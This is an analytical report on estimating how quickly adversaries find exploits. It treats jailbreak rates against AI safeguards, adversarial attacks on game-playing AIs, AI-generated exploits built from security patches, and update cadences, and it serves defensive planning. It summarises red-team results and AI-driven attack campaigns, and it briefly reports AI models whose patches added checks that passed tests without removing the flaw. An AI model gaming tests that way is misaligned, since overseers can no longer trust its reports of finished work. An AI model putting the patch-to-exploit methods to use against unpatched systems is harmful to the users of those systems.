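Estimating how fast adversaries learn requires counting the time they spent searching and finding nothing, which a list of dated exploits leaves out. Drone links that nobody has jammed and chatbots that testers failed to jailbreak are therefore evidence too. Statisticians who study machine breakdowns and patient survival have a standard way to include such cases.

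### Counting the searches that failed

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, which means that adversaries are as likely to find an exploit in the next hour of searching as they were in the first. The best estimate of the rate is then the number of exploits found divided by the total exposure:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{d}{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_m}$$

Here *d* is the number of systems that adversaries exploited, out of *m* in total. Each *t* is one system's exposure until its first exploit or, if nobody found one, until observation ended.

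The formula gives the rate that makes the record most probable. With a hazard rate of λ, a system survives an exposure of *t* with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. A system beaten at *t* contributes a factor of $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the record's probability, and a censored case, still unbeaten at *t*, contributes $e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying these factors gives $\lambda^d e^{-\lambda T}$, where *d* is the number of systems beaten and *T* is the total exposure, including that of censored cases. This product is largest when $\lambda = d/T$.

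Suppose someone watches five systems for up to 100 days each. Adversaries exploit one on day 20 and another on day 40, and don't exploit the other three in that time. The total exposure is 20 + 40 + 300 = 360 days, so the estimated rate is one exploit per 180 days. Averaging only the two successes leaves out the censored cases and gives 30 days, which makes adversaries look six times as fast.

The same thing happens with Anthropic's two tests of its classifiers. The public challenge alone gives a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, but adding the bounty's 3,000 hours, which produced none, lowers the rate to one per 6,700 hours. The combined figure is better only if the two versions of the safeguards were about equally strong. The results are consistent with that but don't establish it.

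An estimate based on one exploit is also very uncertain, with a 95% range from one per 1,200 hours to one per 265,000 hours. The range narrows as successes accumulate. Guo (2019), in *Common statistical patterns in urban terrorism*, used the same kind of estimate for the average gap between attacks in 40 cities. The city with the fewest attacks had 141, and its true average gap could plausibly be anywhere from 14% below the estimate to almost 20% above it.

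If adversaries have found nothing, the estimated rate is zero, which is too optimistic. A reasonable upper limit is roughly three divided by the exposure, because at any higher rate the chance of finding nothing would be below 5%. Taken alone, Anthropic's bounty implies that similar testers would find at most about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

All this assumes that observation ended for reasons unrelated to how close anyone was to succeeding. That is reasonable for the poker program Libratus, whose match had a fixed length, but not for Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended because of a reported attack. Counting the suspension as an ordinary end of observation would make the model look safer than it was.

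### Whether players improved during Arena

If adversaries are learning, their hazard rate should rise, since a constant rate means they are no better at the end than at the start. OpenAI Five Arena seems at first to show such a rise, because people won 42 of 7,257 games (0.58%) but none of the first 458.

If every game had carried the same chance of a human win, the probability of 458 games without one would be:

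$$\left(1 - \frac{42}{7257}\right)^{458} \approx 0.07$$

So a run this long would occur about 7% of the time even if nobody learned anything. That is weak evidence of learning, and it is weaker still because people noticed the late first win only after the event, and some pattern in a weekend of games will always look unusual. Excluding abandoned games doesn't change the 7%, provided that teams abandoned games at a steady rate.

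The calculation also treats the 42 wins as independent, but one team won ten of them. Its later wins show that it had a reliable method, but they are little evidence of how the other teams were doing. If we count each of the 29 winning teams only once, the chance that no team would win in the first 458 games rises to about 16%. WIN.gg reported that three teams had won by game 1,000. A constant rate would produce four on average, and three or fewer 43% of the time.

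Even the 29 teams had some players in common. According to GamesBeat, 115 players beat the bots in competitive games, but 29 teams of five have 145 places, so some people must have won with more than one team.

The entrants also changed over the weekend. Arena opened on a Thursday evening in California. The first win came just after midnight there, which was early afternoon in Thailand, the winning team's home country. If stronger teams joined later, because of time zones or because they had heard about the event, the win rate would have risen without any team improving.

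Measuring in hours instead of games makes the evidence of learning look stronger, but part of the apparent learning is that teams played more slowly at first. If wins came at a constant rate per hour, the first 6 hours and 9 minutes would pass without one only about 4% of the time. Teams played about 75 games an hour in that period, against an average of 93 for the whole event.

A better test would compare each team's later games with its own earlier ones. Another would check whether the gaps between wins shrank more than chance would explain. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) did something similar for wars between pairs of countries. It measured how strongly each gap between conflicts resembled the next, then compared the result with 10,000 artificial series made by drawing the same gaps at random. The gaps did not get steadily shorter or longer. Either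 test would need the order of each team's results, which Berner and colleagues' totals for Arena don't include.

### A progress curve for insurgent attacks

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, looked for a rising rate over years instead of hours. For each province of Afghanistan and Iraq, they measured the gaps between *fatal days*, the days on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier. The dates came from iCasualties, a public website, and ran from the start of each war to the summer of 2010.

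They found that the gaps roughly followed a *progress curve*, a formula that management researchers use for how factories and surgical teams speed up with practice:

$$T(n) = T(1) \times n^{-b}$$

*T(1)* is the gap between the first two fatal days, *T(n)* is the *n*th gap, and *b* controls how fast the gaps shrink. If *T(1)* is 64 days and *b* is 0.5, the 4th gap is 32 days and the 16th is 16 days. If *b* is zero, the pace stays the same, and if *b* is negative, the attacks become less frequent.

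Johnson and colleagues estimated *b* by plotting the gaps on logarithmic axes, where the curve becomes a straight line. The values were scattered around 0.5, from about zero to somewhat above one. For Iraq they used only the years before a turning point around the time of the American troop surge. The gaps generally lengthened after that point, so no single value of *b* describes the whole war. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) later allowed for such changes by fitting *b* to 50 attacks at a time, although it accepted quite loose fits.

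To explain the curve, Johnson and colleagues describe the war as a race between the insurgents and the military. They call the insurgents the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. In their model, the insurgents' lead changes by a step with each fatal day, and the frequency of fatal days is proportional to the lead.

If each step is as random as a coin toss, the lead after *n* steps is typically about the square root of *n*. The gaps then shrink in proportion to $n^{-0.5}$, so *b* is 0.5. If the military never catches up, every step adds to the lead and *b* is 1. If it counters every advance, the lead and *b* both stay near zero.

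This is a neat explanation of why the values centre on 0.5, but it would be hard to prove wrong because it allows any value from zero upwards. The square root is also an average over many races. A single race decided by coin tosses fluctuates, so the theory doesn't really explain why one province follows a smooth curve.

Johnson and colleagues also found that provinces with a long first gap tended to speed up more:

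$$b \approx 0.91 \log_{10} T(1) - 1.25$$

If this holds, a planner could forecast years of attacks from the first two fatal days. The researchers tested this on Kandahar, Kabul and Farah, each time leaving that province's data out of the formula, and thought the forecasts matched the actual attacks surprisingly well. *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, a blog post about the version published in *Science*, objects that an isolated example isn't a validation on held-out data.

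Chance may also explain the formula. With these numbers, the fitted lines for all the provinces cross near one point, a gap of about 24 days at about the 13th fatal day. That would happen if the provinces had similar gaps in the middle of their records and differed mainly in the first few gaps, where there is little data and chance has a large effect. A province whose early gaps happened to be long would then get both a high *T(1)* and a steep line.

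### More attacks or better attacks

The greater difficulty for this report is that the curve measures how often fatal attacks occur, not how quickly insurgents discover weaknesses. The number of fatal attacks depends on how many attacks insurgents attempt as well as on the share that kill, so attacks could still follow the curve even if insurgents used the same bomb design every time.

When insurgents find a weakness, a larger share of their bombs should kill, but iCasualties records only the deaths. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a political scientist's critique on The Monkey Cage, gives a sense of how many bombs are left out. The study it critiques covered 440 fatal bombings in Afghanistan, where troops had found or insurgents had detonated at least 21,000 bombs. In Iraq, it covered about 1,200 out of some 86,000. The number of bombs in Iraq rose for some time while the harm done by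 each one fell, so fatal days could become more frequent even if the bombs did not improve.

In Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, Johnson said that insurgents seemed to follow "a progress curve—or a learning curve" and were trying to learn from past attacks. But in a reply to critics, *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, Johnson (2011) wrote that his team had chosen the term "progress curve" to avoid any explicit link to learning. More insurgents, fewer soldiers or a change in either side's tactics could all produce such a curve. The second position is safer, and it means that *b* can't measure learning without other evidence.

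*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) shows how growth alone produces the same kind of curve. In its model, each cell of a terrorist group takes about the same time to prepare every attack. But each attack attracts recruits, who form new cells that work in parallel. After many attacks, the number of cells is roughly proportional to *n*, the number of attacks so far, so the gap between attacks shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, which is a progress curve with a *b* of 1.

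They then fitted a similar curve to attacks by 910 groups between 1968 and 2008, and estimated *b* at 1.0, give or take 0.1. This matches the model well, but their median gaps fall more slowly, from 124 days after the first attack to 35 days by the twelfth, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.5. Some of the difference arises because the data can't show gaps shorter than a day. The exponent evidently depends too much on the fitting method to be used to distinguish between growth and a race.

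The data also have survivorship bias. Only 23% of the groups carried out more than ten attacks, and slow groups were less likely to reach that number before they broke up or the data ended. The typical gap at the twelfth attack therefore comes from a more active set of groups than the gap at the first. Part of the speedup may reflect this change in which groups are measured, as with the change of entrants in Arena.

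Clauset and Gleditsch found that among 80 groups with size estimates, larger ones had shorter gaps between fatal attacks. Experienced groups' attacks were no deadlier than beginners', which fits growth better than increasing skill as an explanation for the faster attacks. But the size estimates gave only each group's largest membership, to the nearest power of ten, so they can't show that a group grew before it began attacking more often.

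Johnson replied that nobody has reliable counts of insurgents in each province over time. He added that insurgents can't kill soldiers who never leave their base, so the number of insurgents can't be the whole explanation. Both points are right, but growth in that number could still be the main cause in many places. The gaps between fatal days lengthened after the surge, which shows that extra soldiers, who are also extra targets, don't automatically mean more frequent fatal days.

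In his study of cities, Guo found no progress curve. The gaps between attacks fit a constant hazard rate, which means the time since the last attack doesn't help predict when the next will come. He suggests that averaging over a whole city may hide changes on a smaller scale. He also found that attacks became more common over the 13 years, so the rate can't have been strictly constant.

The closest published test of learning is *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which examined 170,350 successful and failed attacks by 3,178 organisations. It counted an attack as a success if anyone was killed, and measured how well a failed attack had gone by the number of people wounded.

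Yin and colleagues concluded that neither luck nor learning was enough to explain their results. The last failed attack before a success wounded significantly more people than the first, which suggests learning, because under pure luck it should have been no better. But learning should also make long runs of failures rare, and they were more common than luck alone would predict.

In their model, each attempt has many parts, and the group either reuses the best recent version of a part or tries a new one. Groups that remember enough earlier attempts keep their good parts and improve steadily, while those that remember too few keep replacing parts that worked. The data showed a similar split. The gaps between failures shortened along a progress curve for groups that eventually succeeded but not for those that never did, although both kinds of group had performed about equally well at first.

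This is better evidence of learning than tempo alone, but Yin and colleagues didn't separate learning from growth. A larger group might both attack more often and wound more people. Long runs of failures could also come from mixing capable and incapable groups, even if the groups don't differ in memory.

Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues (2014), in *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*, found a comparable split. Attacks escalated before a group carried out one that killed 21 or more people, but not among groups that never carried out such an attack. An average over all adversaries would hide the ones who were improving, who pose the greatest threat to an operator.

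### The cases side by side

The table sorts the main cases by the time they measure. "None" marks a censored case.

| Time measured | Case | Calendar time | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exploit | Dota 2 one-against-one bot, professionals | Within a day | At most 9 games |
| First exploit | OpenAI Five in Arena | At least 6 hours | At least 459 games |
| First exploit | KataGo, pass attack | About 3 years | 20 GPU-days |
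| First exploit | Knickebein beams | Under 3 months from discovery | Unknown |
| Reliable exploit | OpenAI Five, best team in Arena | Within 78 hours | At most 7,257 games by all teams |
| Reliable exploit | KataGo, ring attack | About 3 years | 750 to 2,223 GPU-days |
| Reliable exploit | Libratus | None in 20 days | None in 120,000 hands |
| Reliable exploit | Safeguards on biology, AISI's experts | Unreported | 10 minutes to over 7 hours |
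| Reliable exploit | Anthropic's bounty | None in 2 months | None in about 3,000 hours |
| Reliable exploit | Anthropic's public challenge | 6 to 7 days | About 3,700 hours |
| Reliable exploit | Excalibur shell | 6 weeks to several months | Unknown |
| Fix delay | Libratus, common bet sizes | One night | One night's computing |
| Fix delay | Dota 2 bot, early wand | About 2 days | Unreported |
| Fix delay | Fable 5 | About 18 days | Unreported |
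| Fix delay | KataGo, original ring attack | Up to 5 months | Under 1% of training games |
| Fix delay | German night defences after Window | 3 weeks for tactics, 4 to 6 months for radar | Unknown |
| Fix delay | British equipment against infrared triggers | 18 weeks to first use | Unknown |
| Re-exploit | KataGo, later ring attacks | Within 5 months in the best-dated case | 293 to 1,155 GPU-days beyond earlier attacks |
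| Re-exploit | SN2 radar | About 6 months | Unknown |
| Re-exploit | Fibre-optic drone link | No electronic method in about 2 years | Unknown |

These terms fit the military cases only loosely, because each side's fix is a new device for the other side to defeat. Window was an exploit against German radar, so the time Germany took to recover counts as a fix delay. SN2 was part of that recovery, so the RAF's longer strips count as a re-exploit.

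Most of these rows should not be averaged together. In calendar time, a reliable exploit took about 3 days for OpenAI Five, 7 days for Anthropic's challenge and 3 years for KataGo. The average is about a year, which is not close to any of the three. KataGo's three years are also weak evidence of how hard the search was, because hardly anyone was looking for most of that time.

Comparing effort would be fairer, but there is no way to convert between a game of Dota 2, an hour of an expert's time and a day on a graphics chip. Even hours aren't always comparable, because AISI's experts get more done in an hour than participants in Anthropic's public challenge do on average.

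Anthropic's two tests are the best candidates for pooling, because both counted the hours outside volunteers spent looking for a method that worked on a whole set of questions. The later ring attacks on KataGo also share a unit, a research team and a target, but each built on the one before, so they aren't independent measurements of a single rate. Reporting their range of 293 to 1,155 GPU-days is less misleading than reporting their average of about 850.

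For new military equipment, the dates also support nothing more precise than a range of two to fifteen months. Combining equipment with changes of tactics would give a figure too long for the tactics and too short for most of the equipment. How much each side already knew varied between wars, and often mattered more than the type of device.

### Who gets counted

Histories and news reports over-represent systems that somebody beat, which can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose adversaries take 12 months on average to counter a device, at a constant hazard rate, but historians notice only the devices countered within six months. Those devices make up 39% of the total, and adversaries took less than three months on average to counter them. An estimate based on the histories would therefore overstate adversaries' speed by a factor of more than four.

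The formula for censored cases can't correct this, because it requires a record of the unbeaten systems and how long each lasted. Choosing the systems before knowing what happened to them would solve the problem. Clark and colleagues came fairly close to doing this with their 700 software releases, although they chose popular packages, which attract more attackers. AISI's tests are also less selective than news reports, because the institute counts every system it tests, whether or not it breaks it. So far it has broken them all, but its experts are far more skilled than most attackers.

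Differences in attackers' skill cause a separate problem, even in a complete record. Suppose 100 people attack identical copies of a system. Ten are experts with a 50% chance of success each day, and 90 are novices with a 1% chance. On the first day, about 6% of the attackers succeed. After a week, nearly all the experts have succeeded and stopped, so the daily rate among those left is about 1%. Neither the system nor any attacker has changed, but an observer might conclude from the falling rate that the system had become harder to exploit or that people had given up.

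If experts arrive late instead, the rate rises and looks like learning, as may have happened in Arena. Recording each attacker's experience and following the same people over time would separate learning from changes in who is attacking. Pelrine's attempts against KataGo come closest to this, since they show the same person trying several exploits, but he is a single expert who helped develop the attacks.

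Unreported exploits bias the estimate the other way, making adversaries look slower than they are. The share of exploits that outsiders hear about is hard to measure, but if it is one in four, the true rate is four times the estimate. In Arena the share was close to one, because OpenAI's servers recorded every result. It could be small for chatbots and weapons, and it is probably smaller for more valuable exploits, since people have most reason to hide the ones that work best. Collecting more published cases wouldn't correct this error, because the unreported exploits would still be missing.

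## How often a deployed system should be updated

Even a rough estimate of the hazard rate lets an operator work out how much of the time adversaries will have a working exploit. The operator can then compare *update cadences* (how often it changes the system and what prompts each change).

### Updates on a fixed schedule

Suppose adversaries find exploits at a constant hazard rate *r*, and the operator updates the system every *T* days. Assume also that each update removes any exploit and makes adversaries start their search again. The chance that they have found nothing *t* days after an update is then $e^{-rt}$. Adding up this chance over the interval gives the average number of safe days between updates:

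$$\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{r}$$

Dividing by *T* gives the safe share of the time. During the rest, adversaries have an exploit:

$$\text{exploited share} = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

If adversaries need 30 days on average to find an exploit, weekly updates leave an exploited share of 10.8%, and updates every 30 days leave 36.8%. The second share is this large, even though the interval equals the average search time, because search times vary and 63% of searches succeed within 30 days.

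| Time between updates | Exploited share if a search takes 30 days on average | Exploited share if it takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 7 days | 10.8% | 28.1% |
| 30 days | 36.8% | 68.3% |
| 90 days | 68.3% | 88.9% |

When the interval between updates, *T*, is much shorter than the average search for an exploit, adversaries have a working exploit for a share of the time close to *rT*/2, where *r* is the rate at which they find exploits. Halving the interval therefore roughly halves that share. With quarterly updates and a 10-day average search, adversaries have an exploit nearly all the time, and moving to monthly updates helps only moderately.

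### Repairs after detection

An operator can instead wait until it notices an exploit and then repair it. Each cycle consists of the search, which lasts 1/*r* days on average, and the fix delay *D*, during which the exploit works:

$$\text{exploited share} = \frac{D}{1/r + D}$$

If adversaries take an average of 30 days to find a new exploit and the operator takes 3 days to fix it, the system is exploitable for 3/33 of the time, or 9.1%. If the average search time falls to 10 days and the fix still takes 3, that share rises to 3/13, or 23.1%.

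An operator that takes 30 days to notice an attack and one day to repair the system has an exploited share of 51%. An exploit that nobody notices lasts indefinitely. Scheduled updates may protect against unnoticed exploits, but only if they happen to remove weaknesses the operator doesn't know about.

### Where the assumptions fail

That last condition is the weakest part of the calculation. KataGo trained continuously for about three years without losing its weakness to rings of stones, so updating a system doesn't necessarily fix it. If each weekly update has only a 50% chance of removing an exploit, each exploit survives one extra week on average, and the exploited share rises from 10.8% to 26.2%.

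Adversaries may not have to start from scratch after each update. The researchers who attacked KataGo, a Go-playing AI, repeatedly built on their earlier attacks. If what adversaries already know cuts their average search for a new exploit from 30 days to 10, then under weekly updates they have a working exploit 28.1% of the time instead of 10.8%.

Assuming a constant hazard rate can underestimate or overestimate the benefit of frequent updates. Under a constant rate, an adversary who has found nothing is no closer to success than on the first day, so making them start again does not slow them down. If a search instead always takes exactly 30 days and every update erases its progress, updating every 29 days would prevent the adversary from ever succeeding. If updates erase nothing, the same adversary succeeds on day 30 whatever the schedule. Real searches probably involve both luck and accumulated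 knowledge, so the benefit of an update depends partly on whether it makes that knowledge useless.

The estimate of *r* is also uncertain, often highly so when few exploits are on record. If the average search could plausibly take anywhere from 10 to 90 days, the exploited share under weekly updates could range from 28.1% (at 10 days) to 3.8% (at 90 days). An operator should plan for the shorter search if a successful attack would do serious harm.

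### The FlipIt game

The formulas also assume that adversaries search at the same rate whatever the operator does. In practice, they may save an exploit until just after an update, or stop searching if each exploit works for only a few days. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) studies such reactions in a game between an attacker and a defender who both want to control a resource, such as a password or a server.

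Either player can take control at any moment by paying a fixed cost. Neither can see who has control until they move themselves, so a player sometimes pays to take something they already hold. Each player tries to maximise their benefit:

$$\text{benefit} = \gamma - k\alpha$$

Here γ is the share of time the player has control, *k* is the cost of a move, measured in days of control, and α is the number of moves per day. If both players move at regular intervals and each chooses the rate that maximizes their own benefit, the player with the higher cost per move gets zero benefit. If their costs are equal, each has control half the time and both get zero benefit, because the total cost of their moves equals the time they have control.

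Regular timing is best when neither side can react to the other's moves. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that it then beats randomly spaced moves at the same average rate, provided the time of the first move is random. In the exposure model, this is because the system is more likely to be exposed late in a long interval than early in a short one, so the long gaps in a random schedule add more exposure than the short gaps remove. With a 30-day average search, regular weekly updates leave the system exposed 10.8% of the time, compared with 18.9% for updates that come at a constant random rate averaging one a week.

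The result reverses if the attacker learns when the defender last moved and can take control instantly. Against a regular schedule, this attacker moves just after the defender and keeps control almost all the time. The defender should then choose the gaps between its moves at random. If a move is equally likely at every moment, knowing the time of the last one doesn't help the attacker predict the next.

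*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, reports the benefit to a defender who moves at random intervals. The benefit is about 0.13 when both sides' moves cost the same, and 0.75 when the attacker's moves cost four times as much. Adding a fixed wait before each random one raises these figures to 0.15 and 0.85. The paper describes finding the best random schedule as an open problem.

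Updating at regular intervals can still be best when the attacker sees every update, if attacks take time. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015), in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, studied a version in which each attack takes a random time to succeed and the defender never learns whether it has. They count exploited time as the formula for scheduled updates does. In their model, if the attacker draws each waiting time independently from the same distribution, the defender's best reply is to update at regular intervals. That kind of attack is also a best reply to regular updates.

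For an AI system, the choice between regular and irregular updates depends on whether adversaries have exploits in reserve. If they must find a new one after each update, they will start searching immediately under any schedule, so the operator should update at regular intervals. If they have several ready, they can use a predictable schedule to time the next one so that it lasts as long as possible, and the operator should vary the dates.

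A defender who updates a system often enough can make attacking it unprofitable. Suppose each update ends an attacker's control of the system, and an attack costs as much as ten days of control are worth. If the defender updates every nine days, even an attacker who strikes right after each update gets only nine days of control and loses money. An attacker who can't see when updates happen strikes halfway between them on average, so updating every 19 days is enough to deter them, because they would average only 9.5 days of control. This strategy benefits the defender only if updates cost much less than attacks.

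Bowers and colleagues therefore suggest making resets easier for the defender and break-ins harder for the attacker. An operator can restore a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, from a clean copy in a couple of minutes, much faster than reinstalling everything on a physical machine. The operator can also split a secret across several servers so that a thief must break into them all. They also recommend varying the time between password resets instead of following the common 90-day rule.

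FlipIt fits passwords better than it fits trained models. Changing a stolen password makes the stolen copy useless, but restoring a clean copy of a chatbot brings back the same weakness. Repeated updates can therefore keep adversaries out only if they change the weakness being exploited.

### What each update costs

Let *c* be the cost of one update, measured in exploited days that would do the same harm. For short intervals, the total loss per day is about *rT*/2 + *c*/*T*, and it is smallest when:

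$$T \approx \sqrt{\frac{2c}{r}}$$

If an update costs as much as one exploited day and a search for an exploit takes 30 days on average, the best interval between updates is about eight days. Making updates four times as expensive roughly doubles that interval. If each update costs more than 30 exploited days, scheduled updates aren't worth making, because an update prevents at most 30 exploited days on average.

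One drawback of updating a system is that it can introduce new faults. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, to repair six serious software flaws. A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked only some of the routes, or added checks that passed the tests without removing the underlying cause.

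Mierczuk and colleagues chose complex flaws, so routine repairs probably go better. Repairs by newer models may also go better. But their result suggests that it is risky to speed up updates by automating repairs and accepting whatever passes the tests. Updates to trained models can have similar side effects, as when nine rounds of training against ring attacks made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go.

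Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, points out that attackers can adapt as soon as they meet a new defence, while defenders must fix each discovered weakness with a change that is safe to install, compatible with other systems and unlikely to interrupt the service. He concludes that defenders who use AI to attack their own systems can reduce this disadvantage but not eliminate it. His model is theoretical and does not estimate the disadvantage in days.

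### Patches that reveal the flaw

A software patch can also show attackers the flaw it fixes. When a company publishes one, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see which lines changed. Attackers can then exploit the flaw on every machine that hasn't installed the patch. The *patch gap* is the time between a patch's publication and its arrival on users' machines.

Exploiting a known software flaw used to take specialists a long time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in England, came 59 days after Microsoft released a patch.

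Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much AI shortens the process. They gave several models 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, triggered 14 of the patched flaws and turned eight into working exploits. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had taken a median of 19 days to release these fixes after adding them to its public code.

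The same researchers then tested the model on 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. The model built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model triggered 13 of those. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11.

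These tests leave out part of what a real attacker has to do. The Firefox exploits ran against a standalone version of the JavaScript software, not the full browser, and the researchers had switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. An attacker also has to find targets and avoid detection.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI came closer to a complete attack in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

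Setting up and testing the method cost over $100,000, so a first-time attacker would pay more than $1,000. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed, but Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models or better instructions.

Both browsers now release updates every week. Even if every fix went into the next release, it would wait three and a half days on average, which is longer than GLM 5.3 needed. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, since releasing updates more often may not be enough on its own.

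Attackers may already be watching for new fixes. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the case of Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a library for building web servers. His own AI agent built a working exploit in under a minute when told only roughly where to look. He then posted the fix publicly for review, and about ten minutes later his server logged attempts to exploit the same type of flaw. This could be a coincidence, because automated scanners try common flaws all the time. But the fix was public for two weeks before the official release, far longer than an attacker with a similar agent would have needed.

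Madhavapeddy is the developer Schneier quoted on how little information attackers now need. Schneier also cites the programmer Simon Willison's view that open-source projects need new procedures, because their usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready doesn't work at this speed.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the investment firm a16z, describes an attack that caused actual harm. On 31 August 2026, one person directed a few hundred AI agents in an attack on print-management software. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims. In a case like this, the exploited share is a poor measure of the harm, because most of the damage can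 happen within minutes.

AI didn't start this trend. According to Ezra and Zhang, the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023, and it turned negative before AI agents were widely used. Google Cloud likewise doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. A negative average also includes attacks on flaws that had no patch yet, so it doesn't measure how quickly attackers turn patches into exploits. The main change in 2026 seems to be that people with little money or expertise can now do what skilled groups already did.

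Attackers have also begun building tools to generate exploits from patches. In November 2026, Laurente-Ticong reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had found an AI framework designed to do this by analysing the patches.

When developers repair an open-weight model, people can study the new version and use what they learn to attack anyone still running the old one. Companies that run chatbots on their own servers avoid much of this problem because they can switch every user to the repaired model at once, and outsiders can't compare the old and new weights. Outsiders can still notice that a request which used to work no longer does, and try the same method on another company's model.

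### Reprogramming electronic warfare equipment

Air forces have decades of experience with updates that they must test carefully but need quickly. A military aircraft carries a receiver that compares incoming radar signals with a library of known radars. When an enemy changes a radar, specialists have to add the new signal to the library or, for larger changes, rewrite the aircraft's software.

In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) asked the people who carry out this process how long each step takes. The best case is an emergency change that takes priority over everything else.

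| Step | Best case | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the new signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse it | Up to an hour | 1 to 4 days | 3 months |
| Gather intelligence on the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Change the library | Within a week | 6 months | Intelligence never found |
| Change the software of an F-16 fighter | 6 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| Test an F-16 update | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
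| Load the update onto aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

Loading a finished update typically takes three days, while writing and testing new F-16 software takes about two years. An urgent library change for one known radar takes weeks or months from start to finish. These times are estimates from interviews, not logged times, but they differ so much that modest errors would matter little.

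Testing takes so long partly because engineers can't replace parts of the software separately. Changing one function means repeating the security and flight-safety checks for the whole system. There are too few specialists and test computers, and an update that fails goes back for more work. Automating a single step would only lengthen the queue at the next one.

Programmers sometimes avoid the delay by putting misleading entries in the library that make the existing software respond correctly. This gets a fix to aircraft sooner, but the workarounds can conflict with later software and require more testing. They are also a reason to be careful when interpreting a short average fix delay, since somebody may have to redo some of the repairs.

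Vedula and colleagues recommend different update speeds for different situations. For slowly changing radars in peacetime, a year or more may be enough. Important radars that can change their signals need updates within weeks or months. In combat, the Air Force needs updates within hours or days against less advanced enemies, and within minutes at most against radars that change during a mission. Units can already warn each other about a new threat in a few dozen minutes, so reprogramming has to be faster than that to be worthwhile.

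Their main recommendation is for updates in seconds to minutes. It comes from expert opinion and imagined scenarios, not from measurements of how often enemies change their radars. But the process is so much slower than they recommend that even a large error in their figure would not close the gap. If an enemy changed a radar an average of six months after each repair, and every repair took two years, American aircraft would face an unfamiliar radar 80% of the time.

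A process that needs human approval at every step can't work in seconds. Vedula and colleagues therefore want aircraft to carry machine learning systems that recognise new signals and choose responses in flight, an approach called *cognitive electronic warfare*. Engineers would then have to test how the system adapts, because nobody could check each change before the aircraft used it. An enemy might also learn to send signals that teach the system the wrong response. In the meantime, Vedula and colleagues recommend dividing the software into modules and letting crews update libraries in the combat zone.

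### Settings kept for wartime

Armed forces can also prepare changes in advance and keep them hidden. A radar might have frequencies and pulse patterns that its operators never use in peacetime. These settings are called *war reserve modes*, and they also exist for radios, navigation aids and jammers. An enemy can't record a signal that nobody has transmitted, so its aircraft won't have that signal in their libraries when war begins.

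In the exposure model, the adversary's search starts when the operator first uses a setting, not when engineers build it. If each setting protects the system for 30 days on average, three used in sequence give about 90 days of protection. Switching between them may take only minutes, since the engineering and most of the testing are already done. RAND estimates that the US Air Force would need weeks or months to make even an urgent library change, so an enemy with several reserve modes could stay ahead of the Air Force for some time.

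A reserve is limited, though, and each setting loses its value once the enemy has studied it. Nobody can be sure a setting works against a real opponent until they use it, and crews get little practice with equipment they must keep hidden. Spies or captured equipment can also reveal a setting early. Forces also lose the benefit of a useful setting while they hold it back, as the RAF found when it held back Window.

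An operator of an AI system could similarly train a second safeguard and keep it in reserve until someone defeats the first. This would shorten the fix delay, because the operator could switch safeguards before fully understanding the attack. It would work best for systems on the operator's own servers, where adversaries couldn't examine the spare.

A reserve safeguard would have to fail in different ways from the original. Pelrine's ring method beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, even though different people had built the two programs. An operator should therefore test the reserve in private against every known exploit, and against new attacks developed on the original, before relying on it.

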